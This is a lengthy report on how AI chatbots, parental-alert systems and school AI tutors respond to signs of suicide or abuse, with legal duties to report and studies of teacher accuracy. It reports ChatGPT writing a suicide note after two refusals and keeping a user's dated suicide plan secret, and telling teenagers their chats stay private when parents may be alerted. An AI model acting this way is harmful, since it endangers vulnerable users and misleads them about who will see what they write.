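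Common Sense Media inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. But the accounts with weeks of history had presumably also been linked for weeks, so the slow start OpenAI describes would produce much the same pattern. A slow start would not so easily explain why neither of the two alerts was followed by another as the sensitive conversations continued. A better test would be to link a new account, mention nothing sensitive for a week, and then hold one explicit conversation about suicide.

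The testers also found that ChatGPT would tell teenagers it wouldn't tell anybody about their conversations, according to Robbie Torney, who directs Common Sense Media's AI programmes. On an account linked to a parent's, that assurance may be false. A teenager could disclose something because of it and then be confronted by a parent.

OpenAI and Meta do not appear to have published how many parent alerts they send, how many are false alarms or how many cases they miss. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* describes "encouraging engagement from families" with parental controls, but Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* lists the number of linked accounts, how long alerts take and how often they fail as unknowns. OpenAI released its first report on teenage use in October 2026. The report's figures on time spent, covered in Geo News'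 *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), do not show how well the alerts work.

The missing numbers matter because parents may change their behaviour once they sign up. Torney said in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) that parents who believed the company's publicity would expect the chatbot to tell them if their child was in trouble. A parent who expects this might take the absence of alerts as a sign that the child is fine, and not ask. OpenAI warns that its alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss concerns, but the warning is on a help page that many parents will never open. Common Sense Media's institute gets some of its funding from makers of the products it assesses, though it says it keeps full editorial control.

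### England's schools

Beth's school would use a different route, since the Department for Education's January 2026 product standards direct serious concerns to the safeguarding lead. The standards are non-statutory, as Chantler-Hicks points out in *AI used in schools should 'detect signs of learner distress'*, so they serve as expectations for suppliers and a checklist for schools choosing a product.

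Before activating the product, the supplier should require the school to enter the safeguarding lead's contact details and should confirm them. The software then monitors for signs of distress. Besides the signs already mentioned, such as talk of suicide and phrases of isolation, the Department for Education lists negative emotional cues, a sudden rise in requests for help, and references to conditions such as depression, anxiety or psychosis. The software should respond in tiers, starting with "soft signposting" to support pages and rising to a flag to the safeguarding lead. It should also alert the lead to repeated disclosures, or patterns that suggest emotional dependence on the product.

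The department does not say which signs call for which response, so suppliers have a good deal of discretion. Several of the signs are weak. A pupil may mention depression because she is writing a psychology essay, or work until midnight for a week because his exams start on Monday. "I hate this" is a negative emotional cue, but a pupil who says it in a maths lesson usually means the maths. A sensible supplier would answer one weak sign with a link to support, if at all, and save flags for explicit statements or several signs together. A cautious supplier might flag everything, and because the standards don't require anyone to review flags first, the safeguarding lead would have to deal with every false alarm.

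The monitoring also covers pupils who are not in distress. Products should report on the level and nature of every learner's engagement, and give teachers data on how long each pupil uses the tool and how personal or emotional the exchanges are, without directly revealing what the pupil wrote. A teacher might still learn that Beth often writes about her feelings late at night, whereas a parent linked to a ChatGPT account would learn nothing until a reviewer saw a serious concern. Data protection law limits such monitoring.

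At the same time, developers must not build products that draw out personal disclosures. In her speech launching the standards, the education secretary, Bridget Phillipson, argued that AI imitating human social cues can foster "unhealthy levels of trust and disclosure" in children. The standards therefore rule out phrases such as "You can trust me" and discourage persistent questioning without a clear teaching purpose.

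These rules conflict less than they seem to. A swimming teacher doesn't ask pupils about their home life, but should still report a bruise. Similarly, a tutor can keep to algebra and still act on what a pupil volunteers. A remark like Beth's is harder, because one question might show whether she was in danger or merely fed up. Fear of planting the idea of suicide is a poor reason for not asking, since OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* cites research finding that asking people whether they are suicidal does not increase suicidal thoughts or behaviour. A better reason is that a pupil might answer at length, and neither the tutor nor its supplier is equipped to deal with what follows. The English arrangement leaves the question to a trained adult who knows the school.

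That works fairly well at eleven in the morning, but at eleven at night the safeguarding lead is probably asleep. The department expects high-risk alerts to reach the lead "within an agreed timescale", but does not set the timescale or require anyone to be on duty out of hours. If the lead opens Beth's flag at half past eight the next morning, more than nine hours will have passed. The standards list spikes in night-time use as a sign of distress, yet night is when a school is least able to respond.

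The product should still direct Beth to human help at once, which can include a crisis service. That and a conversation the next day may be enough if her remark was ambiguous, but they plainly aren't if she has said explicitly that she will kill herself tonight. A school that buys such a tutor needs to agree in advance who receives the most serious alerts at night, or tell pupils clearly that nobody at school will see what they write until morning. Otherwise a pupil may believe she has asked an adult for help when no adult has read her message.

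### When the recipient is the wrong person

A parent can usually reach a child at night faster than anyone else, but is sometimes the most dangerous person to tell. The limits on what alerts contain help a little. If Beth wrote to ChatGPT that her father hits her and that she wants to die, he would get an alert about the self-harm concern that didn't repeat the accusation. But he might still demand to know what she had typed. She could unlink the accounts beforehand, but OpenAI would notify him.

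The reviewers are in the best position to prevent this, because they can read the conversation before anyone else hears of it. Yet OpenAI's help page, like Meta's announcement, describes no way for them to withhold an alert in such a case or send it to another adult. OpenAI lets a teenager link to only one parent or guardian at a time, so Beth could not add her mother as a second recipient. Nor could she name an aunt through Trusted Contact, which is for adults. Letting teenagers choose a second adult in advance would be a modest change, and it would give them, the users with the least say in who is told, some of the choice that adults already have.

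Unlike a parent in this position, a safeguarding lead can find out more before acting. The lead can talk to Beth alone, check whether teachers have raised other concerns, and then decide whether it is safe to ring home. This makes it better to tell the school first when there is any hint of harm at home, at least during the day in term time.

Trusted contacts are ordinary people who may not know what to do. OpenAI's guidance for them is sound but limited. It suggests finding a private moment, asking plainly about suicide, listening without trying to fix everything, and arranging a time to talk again. If the contact cannot reach the user, they should try another way or another trusted person, and call emergency services if the danger may be immediate. OpenAI also tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe.

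A contact who reads that advice in May may not remember it when a message arrives in November. They may also be on a plane or in a crisis of their own. Each account has only one contact, so there is no second person to try, and OpenAI tells users not to rely on the feature alone. A friend who has already talked with the user about what would help is likely to do better than one who accepted an invitation and forgot about it, so OpenAI has good reason to keep urging users to have that conversation. Whether contacts respond well in practice is unknown.

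Trusted Contact is also least useful to the most isolated people. A user has to think of setting it up while well, have somebody to name and be willing to ask them. Someone who feels like a burden may well refuse to ask, and a person with no close friends or family has nobody to ask. Parental alerts have a similar gap, because they reach only families who have linked their accounts. They may also miss teenagers who give a false age. Common Sense Media's testers used accounts registered to adults and told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, but over many days the accounts never switched to the teenage version.

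Making alerts compulsory would not help an adult who has no one to name as a contact. If such a person says they will die tonight and refuses to call a helpline, the assistant could alert only strangers, which in most places means the emergency services.

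## The view that serious danger creates a duty to report to authorities

Supporters of a duty to report think a company should send the emergency services to a user who is about to attempt suicide, whether or not the user agrees. Many also think it should tell the police about a user who may kill someone else, and child protection services about a child whose parent is hurting her.

Supporters of this view argue that death is irreversible, whereas someone who receives a needless police visit can complain about it afterward. The company may also be the only party that knows of the danger. Society already expects therapists and teachers who learn of such dangers to act, so it seems odd to excuse a company that may learn of many more.

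### What Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT

In the autumn of 2024 Sophie Rottenberg moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. She had a therapist, and her father is a psychologist who studies depression. Her mother, Laura Reiley, later gave NPR nearly 1,800 pages of Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT. Rottenberg had used it mostly for things like recipes and job applications, but she had also given it a prompt from Reddit that made it act as a therapist called Harry.

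Sophie told Harry about her suicidal thoughts. It praised her courage and gave her a list of steps, including seeing a professional and contacting 988. Her therapist never knew, and Reiley says even Sophie's parents and best friend did not know how bad things were before she died in February 2025.

In an interview for RNZ's *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note*, Reiley argued that a human therapist who hears of a suicide plan with a date has to act, by encouraging the patient to enter hospital, having them committed or alerting the authorities. A chatbot has no such duty. Her daughter had told the chatbot, Harry, that she would take her own life after Thanksgiving. She also asked it to write a suicide note, and it did so after refusing twice.

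These messages were far clearer than Beth's remark about nobody noticing if she were gone, and a human reviewer would hardly have had to guess what they meant. But the danger might not have counted as imminent. A company that acts only on imminent danger might not have acted on a plan that was several weeks away, and then assumed after Thanksgiving that the danger had passed.

The Reddit prompt also told Harry above all not to betray her confidence. She might have written much less to a chatbot that could call the police. Reiley believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have come out in her relationships with real people. If so, a chatbot that discouraged her from confiding might have done less harm than one that kept her secret, though nobody can know what would have happened.

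### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

The best-known legal precedent concerns danger to someone else. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist could have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He asked the campus police to detain Poddar, and they held him briefly but released him after deciding that he was rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar later killed her. Her parents sued the university, its therapists and its police.

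According to SMI Adviser, an American information service on serious mental illness, the California Supreme Court's 1974 decision in the case established that therapists had a "duty to warn" a potential victim of predictable danger. The court reheard the case after the American Psychiatric Association protested, and in 1976 it replaced the duty to warn with a broader "duty to protect".

*Back to the Past in California* quotes the 1976 ruling, under which the duty arises when a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person. The therapist must then use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. A therapist may therefore meet the duty without warning anyone, for instance by getting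 the patient into hospital.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that the therapists could owe a duty because of their relationship with their patient, Poddar, while the campus police, who had no such relationship with him or with Tarasoff, owed none. A company that wants to avoid a duty would say it resembles the campus police. Still, lawyers have applied the reasoning well beyond therapy. The Los Angeles Times' *Doctor-Patient Secrecy Has Its Limits* reports that California's attorney general relied on Tarasoff in an advisory opinion that structural engineers must warn the public about buildings that could collapse.

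The ruling was law only in California, but *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* describes how courts and legislatures spread the duty across most of the United States, with important variations. Texas is an exception because its Supreme Court declined in 1999 to create a duty to warn, although state law lets therapists tell the police or medical staff. The Tarasoff family's own case settled out of court, so no jury decided whether the therapists had taken reasonable care.

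The case is awkward for anyone who thinks that telling the authorities is enough, because the psychologist did tell them and Tarasoff still died.

### When the danger is to the patient

In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), parents whose daughter had killed herself argued that her psychiatrist should have warned them, but a California appeal court refused to extend the *Tarasoff* duty to self-inflicted harm. The court did accept that a psychiatrist who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a patient's suicide may be liable for malpractice. The psychiatrist's duty is therefore to give competent care, which may or may not involve telling anyone.

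Confidentiality rules mostly permit clinicians to disclose danger rather than require them to. The American health privacy rules (HIPAA) let a clinician disclose information when they believe in good faith that this is necessary to prevent a serious and imminent threat to the patient or someone else, and when the recipient can reasonably help prevent it. California also lets police officers and certain professionals detain a person for up to 72 hours for assessment if a mental disorder makes them a danger to themselves.

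British doctors have less freedom to share information about adults who can make their own decisions. The General Medical Council, which regulates them, says they should usually respect such a patient's refusal to allow it, even if this leaves the patient at risk of death. The guidance is different if other people are at risk or the patient lacks the capacity to decide.

Reiley is right that a therapist who heard a suicide plan with a date could not carry on as before, but she makes the duty to alert others sound firmer than it is. These precedents support a duty to respond seriously to a suicidal adult and permission to break confidentiality in an emergency. They give much weaker support to a rule that the company must always call the police.

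### What mandated reporters must report

The law is stricter about children. A mandated reporter is someone legally required to report suspected child abuse or neglect. Each American state has its own rules. California applies the duty to listed occupations, including teachers, doctors and therapists, while Texas and New Jersey apply it to everyone.

In California, a mandated reporter must act on "reasonable suspicion", which means the facts would lead a reasonable person with similar training to suspect abuse. They need not be certain or have medical evidence. They must telephone the police or child protection services as soon as practicable, even if they have already told the headteacher, and send a written report within 36 hours. Failing to report is a crime, and the law protects mandated reporters from being sued for reporting.

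Under these rules, Beth's first remark would not by itself require a report, since suicidal thoughts are not evidence that someone has abused or neglected her. A teacher in California who read her later message that her father hits her would probably have to report it. The lists cover only people, so software has no duty under them. A reviewer at an AI company is unlikely to work in a listed occupation.

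England has relied mainly on guidance to get staff to pass on concerns, with one long-standing exception. Since 2015, teachers and regulated health and social care professionals have had to tell the police when a girl under 18 says she has undergone female genital mutilation or when they see physical signs of it.

In February 2025, the government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which set out a wider duty to report child sexual abuse. Adults in England who teach, care for or supervise children would have to notify the police or the local council when they had reason to suspect a child sex offence, for example because a child told them about it or they saw an image. As introduced, the bill made it a crime to deliberately prevent someone else from reporting, but not to fail to report. The duty covered only sexual offences, so a flag that Beth's father hits her would still fall under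 ordinary safeguarding guidance.

### When crisis lines send help without consent

A chatbot may be more like a crisis line than a therapist, because crisis line staff usually can't see the person and may not know who they are. Crisis lines disagree about what to do when a caller in danger refuses help.

The 988 Lifeline tells its counsellors to use the least invasive response that will work. They first try to agree a plan with the caller, such as moving to a safer place or asking a friend to come over. If the danger is imminent and the caller won't or can't cooperate, the counsellor may ask emergency services to find them without their consent. The US government agency that oversees 988 has said that fewer than 2% of calls lead to contact with emergency services, and some of those callers agree to it.

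Samaritans, which answers calls in Britain and Ireland, has traditionally given more weight to the caller's decision, even when the decision is to die. It makes exceptions, such as calling an ambulance for someone who no longer seems able to make rational choices. Trans Lifeline, a North American service run by and for transgender people, does not call the police or emergency services without the caller's consent. It considers police contact itself dangerous for many callers.

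A company could reasonably adopt any of these policies, but users need to know which one applies. Someone who would talk to Trans Lifeline because it won't send the police could be badly misled by a chatbot that sounds equally discreet but might call them.

### What technology companies already report

In 2017, Facebook began using software to look for posts that suggested a risk of suicide. Staff reviewed the posts and could ask emergency services for a wellness check, a visit to see whether someone is safe. The 19,000 referrals that Meta made in 2025 came from this system and its counterpart on Instagram. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* gives the standard for posts as a "credible" risk of suicide and the standard for planned referrals from Meta AI as an "imminent" risk. Meta gives no reason for the difference. A stricter standard for chats would protect privacy,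 but nobody else sees a chat, whereas friends may see a public post and step in.

OpenAI treats different dangers differently.

| What OpenAI finds | Who may hear | When |
|---|---|---|
| A user who may harm others | Police | Reviewers find an imminent and credible risk |
| A suicidal teenager | Parents, then the authorities if OpenAI cannot reach them | The authorities only if harm is imminent |
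| A suicidal adult | A trusted contact, if the user has named one | Reviewers find a serious safety concern |
| Child sexual abuse material or a child in danger | The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which sends reports to the police | OpenAI identifies it on its services |

The rule for teenagers comes from *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025). For adults, OpenAI said in August 2025 that it would not refer self-harm cases to the police, and its April 2026 policy mentions the police only for harm to others. In the most serious self-harm cases, OpenAI has ChatGPT tell the user to seek emergency help. None of the rows clearly covers a child who writes that her father hits her.

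Altman also argued that conversations with AI deserve the kind of legal protection given to conversations with a doctor or lawyer. Supporters of a duty to report can reply that doctors' confidentiality comes with obligations, and that a company seeking similar confidentiality should accept those obligations too. Altman partly concedes this, since he lists threats to someone's life among the exceptions that may justify human review.

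Companies can report on a large scale when the law requires it, as American law does for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026. OpenAI may submit several reports about the same user or image, so the total isn't a count of offenders. Recognising an illegal image is also easier than judging whether someone means what they write.

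OpenAI made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement about possible violence between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 but has not committed to publishing any of these details.

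OpenAI linked to two cases as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots, one of them in Brazil. OpenAI told the FBI about a user, and the FBI told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police arrested the user, a farmer aged 36. They alleged that he had spent two months telling ChatGPT how he meant to kill his son, who was eight, and to attack the police. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The objection is fair, because a violent sentence may read differently beside the question that prompted it.

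### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local secondary school before taking her own life, as the German broadcaster DW reported. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system flagged the suspected shooter's account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers banned the account, but they found no "credible and imminent planning" and did not refer it to the police. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) reports that the chats described gun violence and that staff debated whether to contact the Canadian police.

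The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. After the attack, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. Banning someone may stop a company's product from helping them, but it does not alert anyone who could protect other people, and the company may lose track of the user.

OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account today. The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and regular checks on its software's thresholds. Altman apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

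O'Leary said work on the new criteria began several months before her letter, which would put it before the shooting. She did not mention OpenAI reviewing again the accounts it had banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have found this account in time.

Tumbler Ridge is the strongest example for this view, but it doesn't show that a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have learned of violent chats with no clear plan eight months before the attack, and might have done little more than visit the user. OpenAI also hasn't said how many other banned accounts looked as alarming but led to no violence. Without that number, nobody can tell how many harmless people the police would have had to visit to reach the attacker.

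### What a company doesn't know

The main objection to borrowing duties from clinicians is that a company may know much less about its users than a therapist knows about a patient. A therapist has met the patient, can ask follow-up questions and can see them again. A company may have only an email address and a nickname, and may not know whether the user is writing a novel or whether someone else is using the account. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* raised the practical question of whether OpenAI would contact the police where the user lives or where the company has its headquarters. OpenAI can contact the user's local police only if it knows where the user lives.

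But the company sometimes knows more than the clinician. Harry had received months of messages that Rottenberg's therapist never saw. Companies may also hold payment details and internet connection records that help police find someone. The Brazilian case shows that police can trace a user across borders, but that user had been writing for two months, while someone who says they will die tonight may have only minutes.

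Supporters reply that a company can still take some action when it knows only part of the situation. The Tarasoff court asked for reasonable care in the circumstances, which can mean different steps in different cases. A reviewer who doesn't know where a user is could have the assistant ask, or could offer a live counsellor. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that she would like AI companies to work with services such as 988 so that a trained person could join the conversation. If the company calls the police, it can tell them what it knows, what it is guessing and what ChatGPT wrote in reply.

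This answer is persuasive for small steps, but less so for sending police to someone's home. A vague report gives officers little to work with, and they may go to the wrong address or treat a frightened person as a suspect. A company has more reason to begin with steps the user can correct when it knows less about the situation.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to Beth's school tutor. Her account presumably carries her name, and the school knows her address and which adults live with her. If she wrote that she was going to kill herself tonight, somebody with access to those records could call 999 and send help to the right house. But nobody may read her message until morning, which is a problem with the English standards generally. A companion app that knows her only by a nickname could do far less.

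The number of possible referrals is a problem even for a company that knows who its users are. NPR calculates from OpenAI's figures that about 1.35 million people a week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT. If the company contacted emergency services about 2% of them, roughly the maximum share of 988 calls that lead to such contact, it would make 27,000 referrals a week, more than Meta made in all of 2025. People who call a crisis line differ from people who type to a chatbot, so the right share could be much lower. But even a tenth of that share would mean 2,700 referrals a week, and someone would have to judge which of more than a million users were in immediate danger.

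## How well teachers notice distress

Teachers are the obvious comparison for software that watches pupils for distress. They see most children for hours a day, and schools expect them to notice when a pupil is struggling. Several research teams have checked how often they do.

### How a concern forms

Teachers often become concerned when a pupil changes, such as when a talkative pupil goes quiet or one who always did her homework stops handing it in. Vieira, Gadelha and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of a training program that builds teachers’ capability*, summarise earlier research on what catches a teacher's attention: disruption in class, changes in the pupil's usual behaviour, behaviour unlike that of classmates, trouble with friendships, and poor progress in lessons. In *Secondary school teachers’ experiences of supporting students with mental health issues*, a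 review of qualitative studies, teachers also describe crying, outbursts, withdrawal and anxiety that rises before exams.

Teachers can compare a child with classmates, which few parents can do. A teacher who has taught hundreds of thirteen-year-olds has some idea of how much gloom is ordinary at that age. In *How accurate are teachers’ assessments of children’s mental health?*, published by the Association for Child and Adolescent Mental Health, the psychiatrist Tamsin Ford calls this comparison a vital part of a mental health assessment.

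Teachers then gather more information. In *Teachers' Perceptions of Student Mental Health in Eastern China*, Chinese teachers were asked how they identify mental health problems. Observing pupils or talking to them was mentioned by 25 teachers, while 17 mentioned parents, 13 mentioned classmates and five mentioned other teachers. One teacher had noticed a change in a girl's appearance and then learned from her mother that the girl locked herself in her room. Only four teachers mentioned pupils coming to them with their problems.

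Many teachers ask pupils who seem distressed how they are feeling. *Teacher mental health literacy and its effects on helping behaviors* covers a 2020 survey of 465 teachers in Japan, 80% of whom had recently had a pupil in their class who seemed anxious or low. Of those teachers, 95% had asked at least some of these pupils how they were feeling, and 58% had heard from at least one that they were not feeling well. The teachers were describing their own conduct, so the 95% may be too high. Still, a teacher can check a first impression by asking, which England's rules for classroom AI discourage Beth's tutor from doing.

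### How a school passes it on

In an English school, a teacher who thinks a pupil may be in danger tells the safeguarding lead. A concern about mental health alone may go to someone else, who in most primary schools is the special educational needs coordinator or a member of the pastoral team. The government also wants every school to have a senior mental health lead, who deals with outside services. The school may help the pupil itself or refer them to a specialist service. On average, British specialist services reject or redirect about a quarter of referrals, and in some areas as many as 64%.

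A pilot in Shiraz, Iran, shows how many pupils can drop out of a referral process. *Empowering teachers to screen, guide, and refer schoolchildren* (Afshari, Kaveh and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-hour workshop for 58 teachers and a referral system with four levels. A teacher who noticed signs of a problem completed a questionnaire and sent the pupil to the school counsellor. The counsellor could help directly or refer the pupil to the education department's counselling centre, which could refer the pupil to the district's mental health services. Each level sent advice back to the one below.

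The teachers referred 127 of 872 pupils, and the counsellors judged that 114 of those referred needed care. Staff at the same schools had identified just 22 pupils the previous year, so the workshop seems to have produced many more referrals. But only 50 pupils reached the counselling centre, even though the researchers followed up the rest.

English schools have a similar bottleneck. Soneson, Howarth and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering School Staff to Support Pupil Mental Health*, studied an hour of online training in six English primary schools. Before the training, the median member of staff had discussed 67% of the pupils who worried them with the school's special needs, pastoral or mental health lead. Three months afterwards, the figure was 96%. The median share of those pupils whom the school had referred to an outside service stayed at zero. One coordinator said that support staff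 had assumed she could get a child counselling with a phone call, and were shocked to learn that she couldn't. An AI tutor that reports more pupils to this coordinator will not shorten their wait for counselling.

### How often teachers are right

The best evidence on accuracy comes from a British survey of children aged 5 to 16. *Teachers concerns about pupil’s mental health in a cross-sectional survey* (Mathews, Newlove-Delgado and colleagues, 2020) analysed data on 5,965 children. Teachers had said whether each child had difficulties with emotions, concentration, behaviour or getting on with others, and the researchers counted "definite" or "severe" difficulties as a concern. Clinicians had separately diagnosed the children using detailed information from parents, older pupils and teachers.

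Teachers were concerned about 56% of the children with a disorder (sensitivity) and unconcerned about 94% of those without one (specificity). Since 9.6% of the children had a disorder, only about half of those who concerned teachers had one. In a school of 1,000 such pupils, teachers would worry about 54 of the 96 with a disorder, miss the other 42, and worry about 57 who have none.

Many of those 57 false alarms would be about children who were struggling without meeting the criteria for a diagnosis, and a school might well want to know about them. On a teacher questionnaire that runs from 0 to 40, where higher scores mean more difficulties, pupils with no disorder averaged 15.0 if their teacher was concerned and 4.9 if not.

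A teacher's lack of concern is only weak evidence that a pupil doesn't have anxiety or depression. These conditions, when severe enough for a diagnosis, affected 3.5% of all the children and 2.3% of those whose teachers were unconcerned. Ford told ACAMH that a significant problem is very unlikely if the teacher isn't worried, and only 5% of such pupils had a disorder. But that figure is less reassuring than it looks, because most pupils are well whatever their teacher thinks.

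The second study, *Do school teachers and primary contacts in residential youth care institutions recognize* (Undheim, Lydersen and Kayed, 2016), covered adolescents in Norwegian residential care, where psychiatric disorders are far more common. About three-quarters of the adolescents had at least one. Trained interviewers gave each adolescent a long diagnostic interview. A teacher or teaching assistant and a member of the care staff then each completed a standard checklist of problems, and the researchers counted a score above a set threshold as a flag.

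| Diagnosis | Teachers' sensitivity | Teachers' specificity | Care staff's sensitivity | Care staff's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression and other mood disorders | 45% | 72% | 82% | 50% |
| Anxiety | 44% | 70% | 61% | 60% |
| Conduct disorder (persistent aggression or rule-breaking) | 54% | 75% | 78% | 30% |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | 39% | 88% | 60% | 74% |

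Teachers missed more cases and care staff raised more false alarms. But when the researchers compared the two groups at every possible threshold, they found no significant difference for any diagnosis in either sex. The gap in the table therefore comes largely from where the checklists set their thresholds, rather than from care staff seeing more because they live alongside the adolescents. With a lower threshold, the teachers' figures would have looked much like the care staff's.

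Neither group was good at recognising depression or anxiety. If you pick one adolescent with a disorder and one without, a useful checklist should usually give the first a higher score. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. For mood and anxiety disorders, the checklist scores did so less than 70% of the time, except for care staff's scores for girls with mood disorders, at 73%.

### What training and a rating form add

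Soneson and colleagues asked staff, before training and again three months later, to list the pupils in their class who had mental health difficulties or an increased risk of them. The median share of listed pupils who had no raised score on a standard questionnaire fell from 40% to 25%. The median share of pupils with raised scores whom staff missed also fell, from 69% to 57%, even though the lists shrank from 10% of the class to 7.4%. Staff seemed to be choosing pupils more accurately.

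This result is tentative because the study had no control group, and fewer than 30 staff supplied enough data for each comparison. The same staff also filled in the questionnaires, but only at the end, along with their final lists. A list should agree better with a questionnaire completed at the same time than with one completed months later, so some of the improvement might have appeared without any training. A pupil can also be at increased risk, for instance after a bereavement, without yet having a raised score.

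Cruz, Lamb and colleagues (2021) trained 19 primary teachers in Darjeeling, India, for 12 hours to recognise pupils who needed help (*Teacher Nomination of School-aged Children for Mental Health Services*). After watching their classes for three months, the teachers used a new form to rate each child's need for support from 1 to 9 and to mark whether the child was anxious, disagreeable or withdrawn. Each teacher then nominated two pupils for help. The researchers compared each teacher's judgements with that teacher's answers to a longer, established questionnaire.

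The study reports a sensitivity of 72%, but this figure is the positive predictive value, the share of nominated pupils who had a raised score. Sensitivity as usually defined was about 23%, because teachers nominated 26 of the 113 pupils with raised scores. Specificity was about 94%. Sensitivity was low partly because each teacher could nominate no more than two pupils, however many were struggling. Of the 87 pupils with raised scores who were not nominated, teachers rated 66 as possibly or definitely needing support.

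The rating form agreed only weakly with the longer questionnaire, and Cruz and colleagues concluded that the nominations were accurate mostly because of the teachers' own judgement. The study had no untrained comparison group, so they could not tell how much the training had contributed to that judgement.

The Iranian pilot's headline "sensitivity" of 80.3% has the same problem. It is the share of referred pupils who had a raised questionnaire score. Nobody assessed the 745 pupils whom teachers did not refer, so the number of missed cases is unknown, and the reported specificity of 98% is based on the assumption that all 745 were well.

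### Why misbehaviour is easier to notice

British teachers were concerned about 75% of pupils with ADHD and 70% of those with conduct disorder, but only 41% of those with anxiety or depression. One reason is that silent misery doesn't interrupt a lesson the way throwing a chair does. Low mood also takes more interpretation, and Vieira and colleagues suggest that teachers mistake it for the isolation, grumpiness or laziness they expect of adolescents. In *Perceptions, attitudes, and knowledge of teachers serving as mental health lay counselors*, a Darjeeling teacher recalls a girl who never joined in. Staff assumed this "was her nature" until their training, when they began to encourage her and she took part in a play.

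Teachers recognise anxiety and depression quite well in written descriptions but often miss them in real pupils, so ignorance only partly explains why distress goes unnoticed. Wickson (2021) reviewed 21 studies in *How can we enable education staff to recognise and seek help* and found that between 73% and 98% of education staff correctly identified written descriptions of anxious pupils. With real pupils, one study found that teachers picked out 41% of those with raised anxiety, and in studies of depression in secondary schools the figures ranged from 27% to 58%. In another study, teachers thought a mildly anxious pupil needed help more than a severely anxious one did, apparently because the mild description included more disruptive behaviour.

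Vieira and colleagues found the same gap among teachers at one school in São Paulo, Brazil. They gave the teachers six short descriptions of adolescents, five with signs of a disorder and one who was normal. Before a four-hour training course, 97% recognised conduct disorder as a problem and made a suitable referral, and 80% did so for depression. Only 67% recognised that the normal adolescent was fine. After the training, this rose to 80%. Six of the ten teachers who had been wrong now got it right, but two who had been right got it wrong.

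The teachers had also named 26 of their pupils who might need a mental health evaluation. The researchers matched each of them with an unnamed pupil of the same sex, similar age and the same grade, and asked all 52 to complete a questionnaire about themselves. The teachers had named all nine pupils who reported both emotional and behavioural problems, but only four of the 16 who reported just anxiety or low mood. Twelve of the 26 named pupils reported no significant problems. The sample is small, but the teachers seem to have reacted to trouble in class and often overlooked unhappiness on its own.

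Some of the pupils whom teachers miss may be coping at school, so a teacher can be right about how a child is managing in lessons without knowing how she feels at home. A child with a phobia of dogs can have a good day in class, and social anxiety may show only as a reluctance to speak. Mathews and colleagues found that teachers saw fewer difficulties in pupils who had a disorder but did not worry them than in pupils who worried them but had no disorder.

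### Which pupils teachers miss

Evidence on bias is limited. Boys made up 21 of the 26 pupils whom the Brazilian teachers named. This is consistent with the idea that teachers notice disruption, but the study does not include how many boys the school had or how many of them were struggling. In Darjeeling, girls were 42% of the nominated pupils and 53% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nominations there did not differ by caste, but older pupils who had fallen behind their expected grade were more likely to be nominated.

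In the Norwegian study, teachers' scores flagged 8 of 9 girls with conduct disorder but only 7 of 19 boys. They also wrongly flagged more girls than boys, including 17 of the 39 girls without a mood disorder. Some of this difference comes from the checklist, which counted a girl as a possible case at five points on the conduct scale and a boy at nine. Software that used such thresholds would also flag girls at lower scores than boys.

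The British survey gives no separate accuracy figures for ethnic groups, so it can't show whether teachers overlook distress more often in some than in others. Teachers' reports were also missing for 35% of Black children and 29% of South Asian children, compared with 25% of white children, because either the family had not agreed to contact with the school or the teacher had not replied.

The evidence on disabled pupils has a larger gap. Wickson left out studies that focused on pupils with autism, ADHD or learning disabilities, because these pupils' symptoms may affect how well teachers recognise distress. British teachers were concerned about 66% of autistic pupils, but the concern may have been about the autism itself. If an autistic pupil becomes depressed and withdraws, a teacher who is used to seeing him alone may not notice the change.

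### Distress and maltreatment

These studies tested whether teachers could recognise mental health problems, not whether they could recognise maltreatment. Distress is how a pupil feels, while maltreatment is something another person does or fails to do. A pupil whose father hits her may be cheerful and hard-working at school, and one who cries every day may have a safe and loving home. The evidence also differs. A teacher who suspects maltreatment has to consider injuries, hunger or what the child has said, and it takes an investigation rather than a diagnostic interview to determine whether the suspicion is correct.

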